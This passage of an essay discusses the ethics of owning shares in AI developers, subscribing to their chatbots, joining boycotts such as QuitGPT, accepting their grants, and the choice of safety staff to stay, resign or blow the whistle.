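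Some of the oldest socially responsible investing rested on this kind of principle. Broccardo and colleagues trace it to 1758, when the Quakers of Philadelphia told their members to stop keeping slaves. The Quakers thought slavery was wrong in itself and did not ask how much difference each member's decision would make. Broccardo and colleagues think this attitude suits products that people consider sinful, such as tobacco, better than it suits pollution. Most investors have no moral objection to a company that emits carbon dioxide and would just like it to emit less.

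A critic who thinks that no private company should build superintelligence has a reason to refuse an AI developer's shares on principle, while one who thinks Anthropic should test its models for longer may prefer to own shares and complain, like an investor who wants a company to pollute less.

Profiting from a wrong isn't always wrong. A locksmith earns more when burglaries rise, and a doctor may earn her living treating assault victims. But the locksmith works against the wrong and the doctor helps its victims, whereas the teacher owns part of the company he thinks is committing it. If he keeps the gains for his grandchildren, the people the company endangered get nothing from him.

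The teacher may also profit less than his daughter thinks. If everyone knows that a developer will earn $1 billion from a reckless product, the share price already reflects those earnings. He pays for them when he buys, and the people who owned the shares earlier keep most of the gain. He makes an unusually large profit only if the company does better than investors expected. If profiting is the problem, the objection applies much more strongly to the founders, early investors and employees.

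Paying full price for shares in an AI developer doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to own them. Someone who knowingly buys a stolen bicycle at full price still shouldn't keep it, because it belongs to someone else. The comparison is closest if the company's profits came from something like theft, so that its victims had a claim to the money. It is harder to say who has such a claim when a company has imposed a risk on everyone and nobody has yet been hurt.

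Owning the shares may also change what the teacher wants. If a government proposes a law to slow AI development, the share price may fall, and he might hope the law fails. He can avoid some of this by promising the gains to charity. He could also sell, and would lose little if another investment is about as good.

### Shares held through a fund

Many people own part of an AI developer without having chosen it. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, usually in proportion to their market value. When a developer is added to the list, the fund buys its shares regardless of the fund manager's opinion of it. Suppose the translator who subscribes to the chatbot has a $100,000 pension in such a fund, and 2 percent of the fund is in AI developers. She indirectly owns $2,000 of their shares, perhaps without knowing it.

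She could move to a fund that leaves them out, but she would have to decide which companies to exclude. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, Amazon has invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Nvidia makes chips for most of the industry. A fund that excluded all of them would be very different from the market as a whole.

If an investor excludes only a few companies, her pension will probably perform about as well as before, because she can replace their shares with others that behave similarly. This high correlation between shares is also what makes divestment ineffective in Berk and van Binsbergen's model. An investor can therefore often afford to divest on principle, but has little reason to do so as a way of changing the company.

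Unlike her, a fund also owns enough shares to make it worthwhile to propose resolutions and talk to managers. Broccardo and colleagues argue that funds can attract responsible savers by promising to do so. She could ask how her fund votes and move to one that votes as she would. If a developer's founders control most of the votes, though, the fund may have to rely on persuasion.

If the developers' shares gain 10 percent in a year, her $2,000 becomes $2,200. Giving the $200 to an AI safety group would at least partly answer the complaint that she is profiting, and would probably do more good than changing funds.

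### Holding shares as a hedge

Fear of AI can be a reason to buy shares in the companies developing it. If AI progresses dangerously fast, those companies may become very valuable just when safety work most needs money. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has studied this strategy, known as mission hedging, for charitable foundations. A foundation holds shares that gain value when the problem it fights gets worse, and spends the gains on fighting it.

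Suppose a charity has $1 million for AI safety and will spend it in five years. It thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and it can buy either an ordinary fund or shares in AI developers. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ordinary fund | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Value of the AI shares | $2.4 million | $0.4 million |
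| Harm prevented per $1 million spent | 10 units | 2 units |

The AI shares are the worse investment on average, since their expected value is $1.4 million. But the charity cares about how much harm it prevents:

- ordinary fund: 0.5 × 1.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 9 units
- AI shares: 0.5 × 2.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 12.4 units

The hedge works because the charity has more money when each dollar does more good. If fast progress leaves so little time that extra money is nearly useless, the ordinary fund does better. With only 1 unit of harm prevented per $1 million in the fast case, the ordinary fund prevents 2.25 units and the AI shares prevent 1.6. In this example, the hedge is better only if money does at least 22 percent more good when progress is fast than when it is slow. Many people who fear a sudden disaster think early research is the most valuable, and they should probably spend now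 instead of investing.

The shares may also be a poor guide to danger. Anthropic's rose 17 percent on their first day and were down nearly 15 percent at one point on the second, but nobody thinks the risk of extinction rose and fell with them. A serious accident could make AI more frightening but the shares worthless, if governments responded by closing the company. The charity might also invest in one developer, only for a rival to build the dangerous model. It could spread its money across several developers and chipmakers, but that wouldn't help if the whole industry's shares collapsed just before the money was needed.

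The objection that a charity shouldn't fund the problem it is trying to solve is strong when the charity provides a struggling developer with money it couldn't get elsewhere. It is weak when the charity buys existing shares in a company worth over a trillion dollars, if Berk and van Binsbergen are even roughly right that such trades have little effect on the cost of capital. The charity would still have to explain to its donors why it owns the shares, and its staff might become less willing to criticise a company whose success funds their salaries.

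An individual can use the same strategy, but only if the gains go to the cause. A man who buys AI shares as a hedge against disaster but spends the profit on a holiday home has only invested in AI. He could reduce the temptation by putting the shares in a charitable account from which he can't take the money back. The translator might have a different reason to hold a few shares herself, because the progress that raises their value could also put her out of work.

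## Buying products, accepting grants and joining boycotts

The translator pays $20 a month for her chatbot, or $240 a year. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. If her chatbot is ChatGPT, her subscription is about one 290-millionth of that revenue.

If OpenAI's total revenue raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and her share would be about a quarter of a life. That is a large harm compared with the benefit of saving a few hours each week. But she can use this figure only if her share of the total equals the difference she makes.

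### The threshold argument

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that a single purchase usually makes a difference in expectation. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two even if one of those people had stayed away. If exactly 75 people buy one, he orders three crates, but he would have ordered only two if one of them had stayed away. A customer who doesn't know how many others are buying therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of changing the order by 25 chickens, an expected difference of one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect larger by the same factor.

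Now suppose an AI developer rents a block of computers for every 10,000 subscribers, and each block costs what 10,000 subscribers pay in a year, $2.4 million. One cancellation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the company rent one block fewer:

(1 ÷ 10,000) × $2,400,000 = $240

The expected cut in the company's spending is exactly what the translator stops paying.

### Buffers and other responses

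Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that customers often know more than Kagan assumes. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For the threshold argument to work, each buyer would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering those 5,000 extra shirts. But anyone who knows Richard's sales record can see that the chance of his selling exactly 18,001 is far smaller. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain enough slack to absorb one person's purchase similarly.

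Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, adds that a company which loses 1,000 sales need not cut production by 1,000, because it can advertise more or find new buyers. An executive at a large agricultural company told her that the gluten-free trend had shrunk the market by about 5 percent, but that his company had not reduced its wheat production at all.

An AI developer also has buffers against a fall in subscriptions. It may have signed contracts for computers years in advance, and it can borrow, sell more shares or look for business customers.

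Nefsky thinks a person can help to bring about a change without making a difference to whether it happens, so she doesn't conclude that refusing to buy is pointless. If many people have to stop buying before a company will change, each person who stops is doing something that somebody must do. She admits it is hard to explain how this counts as progress if the outcome would be the same anyway. Her idea is more convincing when enough other people might join in. If nobody else were thinking of cancelling, the translator would find it hard to see her own cancellation as a step towards anything.

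### When the argument survives

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, defend a more modest version of the threshold argument. They cite an economic estimate implying that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The expected effects of those million purchases have to add up to about 760,000, so they can't all be close to zero. A shopper should therefore assume her own purchase has roughly the average effect, unless she has reason to think it is unusually ineffective.

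Even if production changes only in large jumps, a buyer doesn't know how close total sales are to the next jump, so she has to average over the possibilities when estimating the effect of her purchase. Isaacs and colleagues estimate that buying one chicken leads to more than 0.6 extra chickens in expectation. They also point out that waste doesn't have to absorb a drop in sales, because a shop that always orders 1,000 more chickens than it expects to sell will still order fewer when its sales fall.

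The argument therefore holds if large changes in sales affect what the company does, and if the customer can't tell that sales are far from a threshold. Suppose a developer will build a $240 million data centre only if it has at least 50 million subscribers at the end of the year. The expected effect of one subscription on that decision depends on how many subscribers the customer believes there will be.

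| Total subscribers, with every number in the range equally likely | Chance that one subscription is decisive | Expected effect on spending |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5 to 50.5 million | 1 in 1 million | $240 |
| 45 to 55 million | 1 in 10 million | $24 |
| 40 to 42 million | 0 | $0 |

If the company instead built one such data centre for every million subscribers, the second row would also come to $240, because the range would contain ten thresholds rather than one.

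Nobody seems to have estimated how much an AI developer cuts its spending when its revenue falls, so the translator can't use the 0.76 from the chicken market. But zero looks like a worse guess than the average. Unlike an unsold chicken, which rots, her $240 stays in the company's account until it helps to pay for something. Revenue also attracts investors. If they value a developer at 20 times its annual revenue, her subscription adds $4,800 to its valuation.

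If a customer pays $240 a year for a chatbot and answering her questions costs the company $150, the company loses only $90 when she leaves. If she moves to a rival's chatbot, the rival gains about as much as the first company loses, so she has done good only if the rival is the better company.

### How boycotts work

Boycotts seldom work by reducing sales, even though thousands of customers may cancel at once. King (2011) distinguishes between disrupting a company's business directly and damaging its reputation through the media. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, Brayden King explains that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, and that media attention matters more than the number of people who sign a petition.

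King studied 133 American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, which targeted 177 companies. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management, and the target's share price fell by an average of 0.7 percent for each day of national media coverage. National newspapers had covered all of these boycotts, so the success rate for boycotts in general is probably lower. King and Sarah Soule also studied protests over 28 years. They did not find that bigger protests damaged share prices more than smaller ones, or that boycotts did more damage than other kinds of protest, although they had expected both, BYU News reports.

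Sales records also suggest that customers rarely change their habits. Danye Wang looked at shop visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that consumers' attempts to make companies more socially responsible rarely succeeded, and that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power. A boycott can raise sales for a while, because the publicity works like advertising. Anna Tuchman, who studied a boycott of the food company Goya, says in Bomgardner's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* that the effects don't seem to last long.

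If boycotts work mainly through publicity, the threshold argument is a poor guide to whether to join one. Somebody who gets a newspaper to cover the campaign may add far more than the hundred-thousandth person to cancel quietly, who may add almost nothing. The translator would probably achieve more by telling the company and her colleagues why she is leaving than by leaving silently.

### QuitGPT

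The largest boycott of an AI developer in 2026 was QuitGPT, which urged people to stop using ChatGPT. It began as a protest against political donations by OpenAI's leaders and the company's government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports that the agreement came hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the same deal on ethical grounds.

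The organisers' own figures rose from 700,000 people, reported in Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, to 1.5 million and then 2.5 million. The last figure, from FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, includes people who cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so it would have lost less than 0.3 percent of them even if all 2.5 million people had left.

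Independent measurements show that some people did leave. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, uses data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower:

- On Saturday 28 February, the number of Americans who uninstalled the ChatGPT app was 295 percent higher than the day before.
- Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month.
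- The number of daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and 5 percent on the Sunday, but was then only 2 percent lower than a week earlier.
- The number of daily users worldwide rose by 3 percent on the Monday.

Nobody can work out how many people the 295 percent represents without knowing how many normally uninstall the app. People can also delete the app and keep paying. The small fall over the week suggests that much of the weekend drop was normal.

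Anthropic was the clearest winner. By Sensor Tower's count, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time on 2 March. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports that Similarweb, another analytics firm, cautioned that the Pentagon dispute may not have been the only cause. The shift was a good result for people who wanted to reward Anthropic for refusing the contract, but for those who think all the developers are endangering everyone, it mostly moved money from one developer to another.

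The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* asks how many people would have to quit to noticeably reduce OpenAI's revenue. If all 2.5 million people counted as joining the boycott had been paying $240 a year and had cancelled, the company would have lost $600 million a year, less than 1 percent of the revenue reported in September. The real loss must have been much smaller, since many of them had only promised to quit or shared a post.

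OpenAI kept growing, but it might have grown faster without the boycott, so its growth doesn't prove that the boycott failed. The organisers' main aims were political, and revenue and uninstalls don't measure whether the boycott made OpenAI more careful about its next military contract.

The actor Mark Ruffalo urged his followers to join the boycott. An argument of Nefsky's applies to celebrities like him. If an ordinary person's purchases matter only when they influence others, a celebrity who persuades thousands of fans to change theirs is persuading most of them to do something pointless. But King's research suggests that a crowd of ordinary people can make a boycott newsworthy even if the company never notices the lost revenue.

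### What other arrangements give the company

A subscriber mostly gives a developer money, while people who build on its models, work with it or accept its funding also support it in other ways.

| | What the company gains | What the other side can do to limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Fees, a bigger user base to show investors and perhaps data from conversations | Refuse the use of her data for training, where the company allows this, and pay only in months when she needs the chatbot |
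| Product built on its models | Fees from every use, new uses for the models and customers who come to depend on them | Design the product so that it can switch to another model, and avoid advertising the developer |
| Academic collaboration | Research, contact with students it may want to hire and the university's good name | Insist on the right to publish without approval, and disclose the arrangement |
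| Company grant | Reputation, and influence if the recipient needs the money | Keep the grant to a small part of the budget, and refuse conditions |
| Employee's donation | Little directly, but the recipient may hesitate to criticise the donor's employer | Raise money from people who work elsewhere, and sell donated shares at once |

A successful product can add far more to a developer's income than a subscription. If a reading app has 10,000 users and pays a developer $5 a month for each of them, the developer receives $600,000 a year, the same as it would from 2,500 subscriptions. Some of those users would have paid for a chatbot anyway, but the app's designer still affects the developer's income much more than the translator does.

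### Matuschak on building with AI

In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), the designer Andy Matuschak tries to work out what he may ethically build. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and he wanted to use language models in new software for reading. He was worried about unemployment, misuse and accidents, and would not have felt comfortable making the models themselves more powerful.

People in San Francisco told him that his effect on the pace of AI would be imperceptible. He thought they were basically right about his direct effect but had left out his influence. Young designers admire his work and might follow him into AI. Start-ups copy his ideas, which attracts more investment, and he couldn't expect them to share his ethics.

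Matuschak then asked what would happen if everyone felt free to build AI tools that seemed useful and low-risk. He thought this could destroy jobs faster than workers could retrain. Kagan mentions this kind of test too, but doesn't rely on it, because it can condemn an act that does no harm. Matuschak didn't treat it as decisive either. A rule against all inventions that replace workers would have ruled out the steam engine, so he looked for a narrower rule, but found that nobody could predict an invention's effects well enough to apply it.

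He also drew on religious ideas to examine his motives. Buddhism helped him to notice when he liked a project because other people would admire it. In the end, he decided that the reading software was acceptable for the time being, and made several commitments:

- to release AI systems only if he thought they were likely to bring significant social benefit;
- not to promote other people's AI systems uncritically;
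- not to work on anything likely to put many people directly out of work, cause a disastrous accident or serve as a weapon;
- to try giving the public some say in whether he released his first AI project.

He accepted that the third commitment ruled out self-driving cars for now, even though they might prevent many deaths.

A designer who keeps these commitments avoids hype, so she gives a developer little free advertising. The commitments do less to limit how much she pays the developer. Matuschak doesn't discuss how much his software would earn the company whose model it used, or whether he should prefer one company to another. Avoiding publicity also mattered more in 2023, when fewer people had heard of these models. A designer today could keep Matuschak's test of social benefit and add a limit on how much she pays any one developer.

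### Taking the company's money

Unlike a subscription, a grant takes money out of an AI developer. But the developer probably has a fixed budget for grants, so if a charity refuses $500,000, the money will go to another organisation rather than be spent on computers. The effect of accepting therefore depends on how the charity compares with that organisation, which may be less useful or more willing to praise the company.

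The main danger is to the charity's independence. If its budget is $2 million, the grant pays for a quarter of its work, and its director will think about the salaries the grant covers before she publishes a critical report. If the grant were only 5 percent of the budget, the charity could afford to lose it. The developer could also pay three years' money in advance, so that it can't threaten to stop. The director might still hope for a second grant, but she can announce that the charity won't apply again.

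Academics face a similar problem even when they take no money from a developer. A professor who studies unreleased models needs the company's permission to see them, and may soften her conclusions to keep it. METR takes no money from developers but still depends on them for access. The right to publish allows researchers to release a finished study, but doesn't guarantee them access to the next model. A professor who also works on models that anyone can download has less to lose.

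An employee's donation is usually easier to accept, because the money belongs to the employee, who might otherwise spend it on a house, and the company need not know about the gift. However, a charity can become dependent on one company's staff without noticing. Suppose 40 employees of the same developer each give $25,000 a year, which together makes up half of the charity's $2 million budget. The charity could easily manage without any one of them, but a report accusing their employer of recklessness might offend all 40.

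Equity makes this worse, because a charity that has been promised shares over the next ten years will receive more if the company does well, and this may bias its staff in the company's favor. Selling each gift immediately doesn't remove their interest in the gifts still to come. That is acceptable for a charity that distributes malaria nets, but one that grades AI developers on safety should probably turn down such a pledge from the staff of any company it grades.

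## Staying, objecting and resigning

The safety researcher who has twice delayed a release will have to decide again next year whether to stay. He knows far more about the company than an outsider does, but he also has a good salary, colleagues he likes and perhaps millions of dollars in equity, all of which he would rather keep. So the first question is whether he would notice that he ought to disagree with the company, and only then what he should do about it.

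### Whether insiders can trust their own judgement

When Joe Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic, a commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, since he might one day have to say a model was unsafe. The commenter thought one of the most basic precautions for such a job was to make sure that saying so wouldn't cost him a fortune.

An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that owning it hardly affected their decisions. They didn't notice their shares influencing them when they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. Someone else answered that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee accepted that readers might reasonably doubt their account, but thought that other things biased them far more, such as the people around them, a secure and prestigious job and the feeling of being in the know.

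Another participant drew the opposite conclusion from the claim that colleagues distort a person's views more than money does, arguing that someone who believes it should refuse the equity and also plan how to resist their colleagues' influence. That seems right, since a second source of bias doesn't make the first one harmless.

Experiments give some reason to doubt the employee's self-report. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a series in which pairs of people read the file of a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement, with a few dollars at stake. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge would award and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so both had a reason to be objective.

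| When they learned their roles | Average gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the file | $18,555 | 28% |
| After reading the file | $6,936 | 6% |

Everyone read the same file, so the larger gap must come from reading it with a side to defend. A researcher who receives equity before test results is in the same position as the people in the top row. But taking a side may be enough to cause the bias, so the experiment doesn't show that money caused it and can't settle whether equity or colleagues matter more.

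Warning people about the bias didn't help. They expected it in their opponents but not in themselves, much as the Anthropic employee's critics would predict. But asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the average gap from $21,783 to $4,674, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 to 4 percent.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for a decision like dropping out of the race, which could cost staff a great deal of money. But he also gave weight to the fact that the money could go to charity, support his family or make him freer to leave.

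The sums for charity can be very large. An Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that the company adds three dollars for every dollar of equity that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their equity. An early employee with $10 million of shares could give $5 million and have the company add $15 million. If she refuses equity, charities lose that $20 million. Later staff get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of their equity, so with the same holding they could direct $5 million to charity, including the match.

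Promising the shares to charity removes the selfish part of the conflict, but the employee still wants the price to rise. If she thinks $20 million would save thousands of lives, she may care about the share price more than a colleague who wants a bigger house.

A company could avoid most of this by paying safety staff the value of their equity in cash. If they gave up their equity and got nothing in return, they would earn much less than capabilities staff, and some good researchers would choose capabilities work instead. Carlsmith wasn't sure which rule would be best for everyone. He decided to accept the equity for now, manage his finances so he could afford to leave, and give up the shares later if his role or his view of the downsides changed. The case for refusing equity is strongest for people who decide whether a model is safe to release, since one of their decisions can move the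 share price.

### Limits set in advance

Employees can also try to protect their judgement before they have to decide whether to stay. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", meaning pay so good that people stay longer than they think they should. It advises staff to keep friends and savings outside the company, and to keep asking themselves whether they could still leave.

Ben proposed a stricter rule in his debate with Lawrence. A new employee would publish her limits and would have to quit if two of three friends told her to.

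A written limit is useful only if the employee can tell when the company has crossed it. "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" leaves her to decide what counts as serious, and she is biased. "I will leave if the company drops its pledge to pause" is much better. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, and an employee who had written that limit would have had to resign or explain to her friends why she had changed her mind.

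However, nobody can foresee everything that will matter. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said that he couldn't name a level of capability at which he would stop building AI. Speaking only for himself, he said it would depend on the evidence that the AI was malign and, in doubtful cases, on whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act. He was discussing when a company should stop, but an employee deciding when to resign has the same difficulty. If she commits to a limit in advance, she might have to leave just when she could do most to prevent a disaster.

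Crossing most limits should therefore trigger a review by outsiders, not an automatic resignation. Some acts need no review, though. An employee can decide in advance never to help deceive a regulator, for example, and she is unlikely to regret that decision.

The panel of friends has its own weaknesses. Suppose each friend would give the right advice 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of the three are right is:

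0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

So the panel does somewhat better than one friend. But all three depend on what the employee tells them, so if she leaves out the bad news, they will all make the same mistake. She may also have promised not to share the test results they most need to see. She can also choose friends who are likely to tell her to stay.

She could reduce these problems by choosing at least one panel member who disagrees with the company and by writing out the best case for leaving before each meeting. The lawsuit experiments suggest that writing out this case would do more good than reminding herself that she might be biased. She could also promise a year's salary to charity if she ignores the panel's advice, since the panel otherwise has no real power to make her leave.

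### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means leaving it, as when a customer changes shops or an employee resigns. Voice means staying and trying to change it, for example by complaining to the manager.

Employees' objections can be more effective when they might resign. Suppose delaying a release would cost a company $50 million, and ten researchers threaten to resign unless it waits. Each departure would cost $10 million in lost work. If managers think there is a 60 percent chance that the researchers mean it, the expected cost of ignoring them is 0.6 × 10 × $10 million = $60 million, so delaying would cost less. If managers put the chance at 40 percent, the expected cost falls to $40 million, and going ahead would cost less.

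Anything that makes leaving painful, including unvested equity, therefore weakens an employee's objections. An employee who takes 80,000 Hours' advice and stays ready to quit has more influence, even if she never quits.

The clearest example of employees' power comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalls that the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Altman had appeared willing to take them to Microsoft, so they could quit without being out of work, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. He returned, and most of the board left. The board's job was to restrain the company, so employees can use their power against safety as well as for it.

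Exit can also weaken voice by removing the people most likely to speak. Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though customers could use lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so they no longer complained to the railways. Suppose a developer has a safety team of 20, and 12 of them oppose a release. If five of the 12 resign and the company replaces them with people who have no objection, the opponents become a minority of seven.

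Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. The two leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, left in May, and the company dissolved the team almost immediately, according to Lawfare. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI's safety research staff, which Daniel Kokotajlo, who had himself resigned, described as decimated. Gizmodo also remarked on the high turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders.

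This doesn't show that they should have stayed. If the team couldn't get computing power, it already had little influence inside the company, and Leike reached far more people by resigning. Threats to leave are also worthless if nobody carries one out. Resignations weaken internal opposition most when objectors leave one at a time, because the company can absorb each departure and each one makes the next objection weaker.

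Hirschman also saw that when an organisation threatens everyone, its members may feel more obliged to stay as it gets worse, because leaving wouldn't protect them and staying might let them prevent some of the harm. The belief that staying prevents harm could justify staying through any decline. A safety researcher can test it by asking what harm he has prevented in the past year. Managers may also come to treat a regular objector as the office pessimist, listen politely and then do what they had planned, as Hirschman thought had happened to officials who doubted the Vietnam War.

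### When an employee should go public

Suppose a tester finds that a new model can help a novice make a nerve agent. Her manager deletes the finding from the safety report, and the company plans to release the model in a month. She can't assume that someone else will reveal the finding, because hardly anyone else knows.

The philosopher Richard De George developed his account of whistleblowing partly from the case of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. In his textbook *Business Ethics*, he says that an employee may go public if:

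1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
2. she has reported the danger to her immediate superior;
3. her superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried everything else available inside the company, up to the board.

She is obliged to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
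5. she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that this is worth the risk to herself.

Michael Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objects that real whistleblowers often can't prevent any harm. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Boisjoly testified about this after the shuttle exploded and all seven astronauts died. De George's conditions can't explain why he ought to have testified.

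Davis thinks that people like Boisjoly have a duty to tell the truth because staying silent would make them complicit. On his account, someone must reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily and believes that it is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks out. These beliefs must be justified and true, but she doesn't need to expect that speaking out will prevent any harm.

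The two theories often give different answers about the hidden test.

| Who knows | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| The tester, who has copies of the results and has told the board | Must go public if this is likely to change something and worth the risk, and otherwise may | Must go public, because the false report uses her work |
| The tester, who has told the board but has no copies | May go public, but doesn't have to | Must go public if her beliefs are justified and true |
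| The tester, after the company has quietly withdrawn the model | The conditions no longer hold, because the danger has passed | Must still go public if the company stands by the report |
| The cook, who overhears two managers discussing it | May go public if telling the board achieves nothing, but doesn't have to without documents | Probably doesn't have to, because making lunch hardly contributes to the deception |

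Davis's theory better explains why the tester has a heavier duty than the cook. It also implies that it isn't enough for the tester to resign quietly, because the company would still be using her work in a false report. De George's theory focuses more on the people who might die. If the cook found a copy of the deleted results and could stop the release by sending it to a newspaper, it would be odd to say that she was free to ignore it because her job is cooking.

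De George's third condition, that she first work through every internal channel, is dangerous when there is little time. Doing so could easily take longer than a month, and would give the manager warning and a chance to destroy the evidence. The tester should tell the board quickly, and may go outside the company sooner if waiting would defeat the purpose. She also has to choose whom to tell, and can warn a regulator that the model helps people make a nerve agent without publishing instructions for making it.

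### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. This leaves a gap, because a developer can do something extremely dangerous without breaking the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

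The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would fill part of the gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation if they disclose security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. It wouldn't pay them a reward. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

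California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, already has a narrower law. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the right authority, so leaks to journalists aren't covered. The Act would probably protect the tester if she went to the attorney general, but it wouldn't protect the cook.

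Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Such fraud could include hiding a safety failure that investors would want to know about.

A legal right is of limited use to an employee who can't prove why the company dismissed her. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

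A similar dispute began on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he was told verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

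The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of giving details of its model designs to an outside researcher, partly through disappearing messages. The three deny breaking any rules.

On 10 September Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans, and the next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he could say so, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI kept them on for another three weeks, which is weak evidence against the idea that it fires people simply for criticising it. But it hasn't published the evidence against them.

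Whatever OpenAI's reasons for firing the three researchers, other staff may become more afraid to talk to outside safety groups. The researchers said in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that this was already happening. The California law would have done little for them if the dispute really was about messages to an outside researcher, because he isn't one of the people the law lets employees report to.

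### What objections have achieved

Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 is one of the few that seem to deserve credit for what the company did next. When he left, OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. Journalists reported the terms, and OpenAI withdrew them.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and the publicity led the company to drop the terms, and it is hard to think of another explanation. It had used them for some time and dropped them just after the coverage. The complaint was also about one specific practice that was easy to end. But Kokotajlo's resignation alone would not have been enough, since other people had left and signed.

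Two resignations in February 2026 have had much less visible effect. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned, warning that "the world is in peril". In the same week, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned and wrote in the *New York Times* that advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users in ways nobody has the tools to understand, as Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) reports.

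Neither departure is known to have changed a policy. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so Sharma's warning evidently didn't make the company more cautious on that point. His warning was so general that it is hard to say what would count as a response. Hitzig objected to a particular product, which gave readers and regulators something definite to examine.

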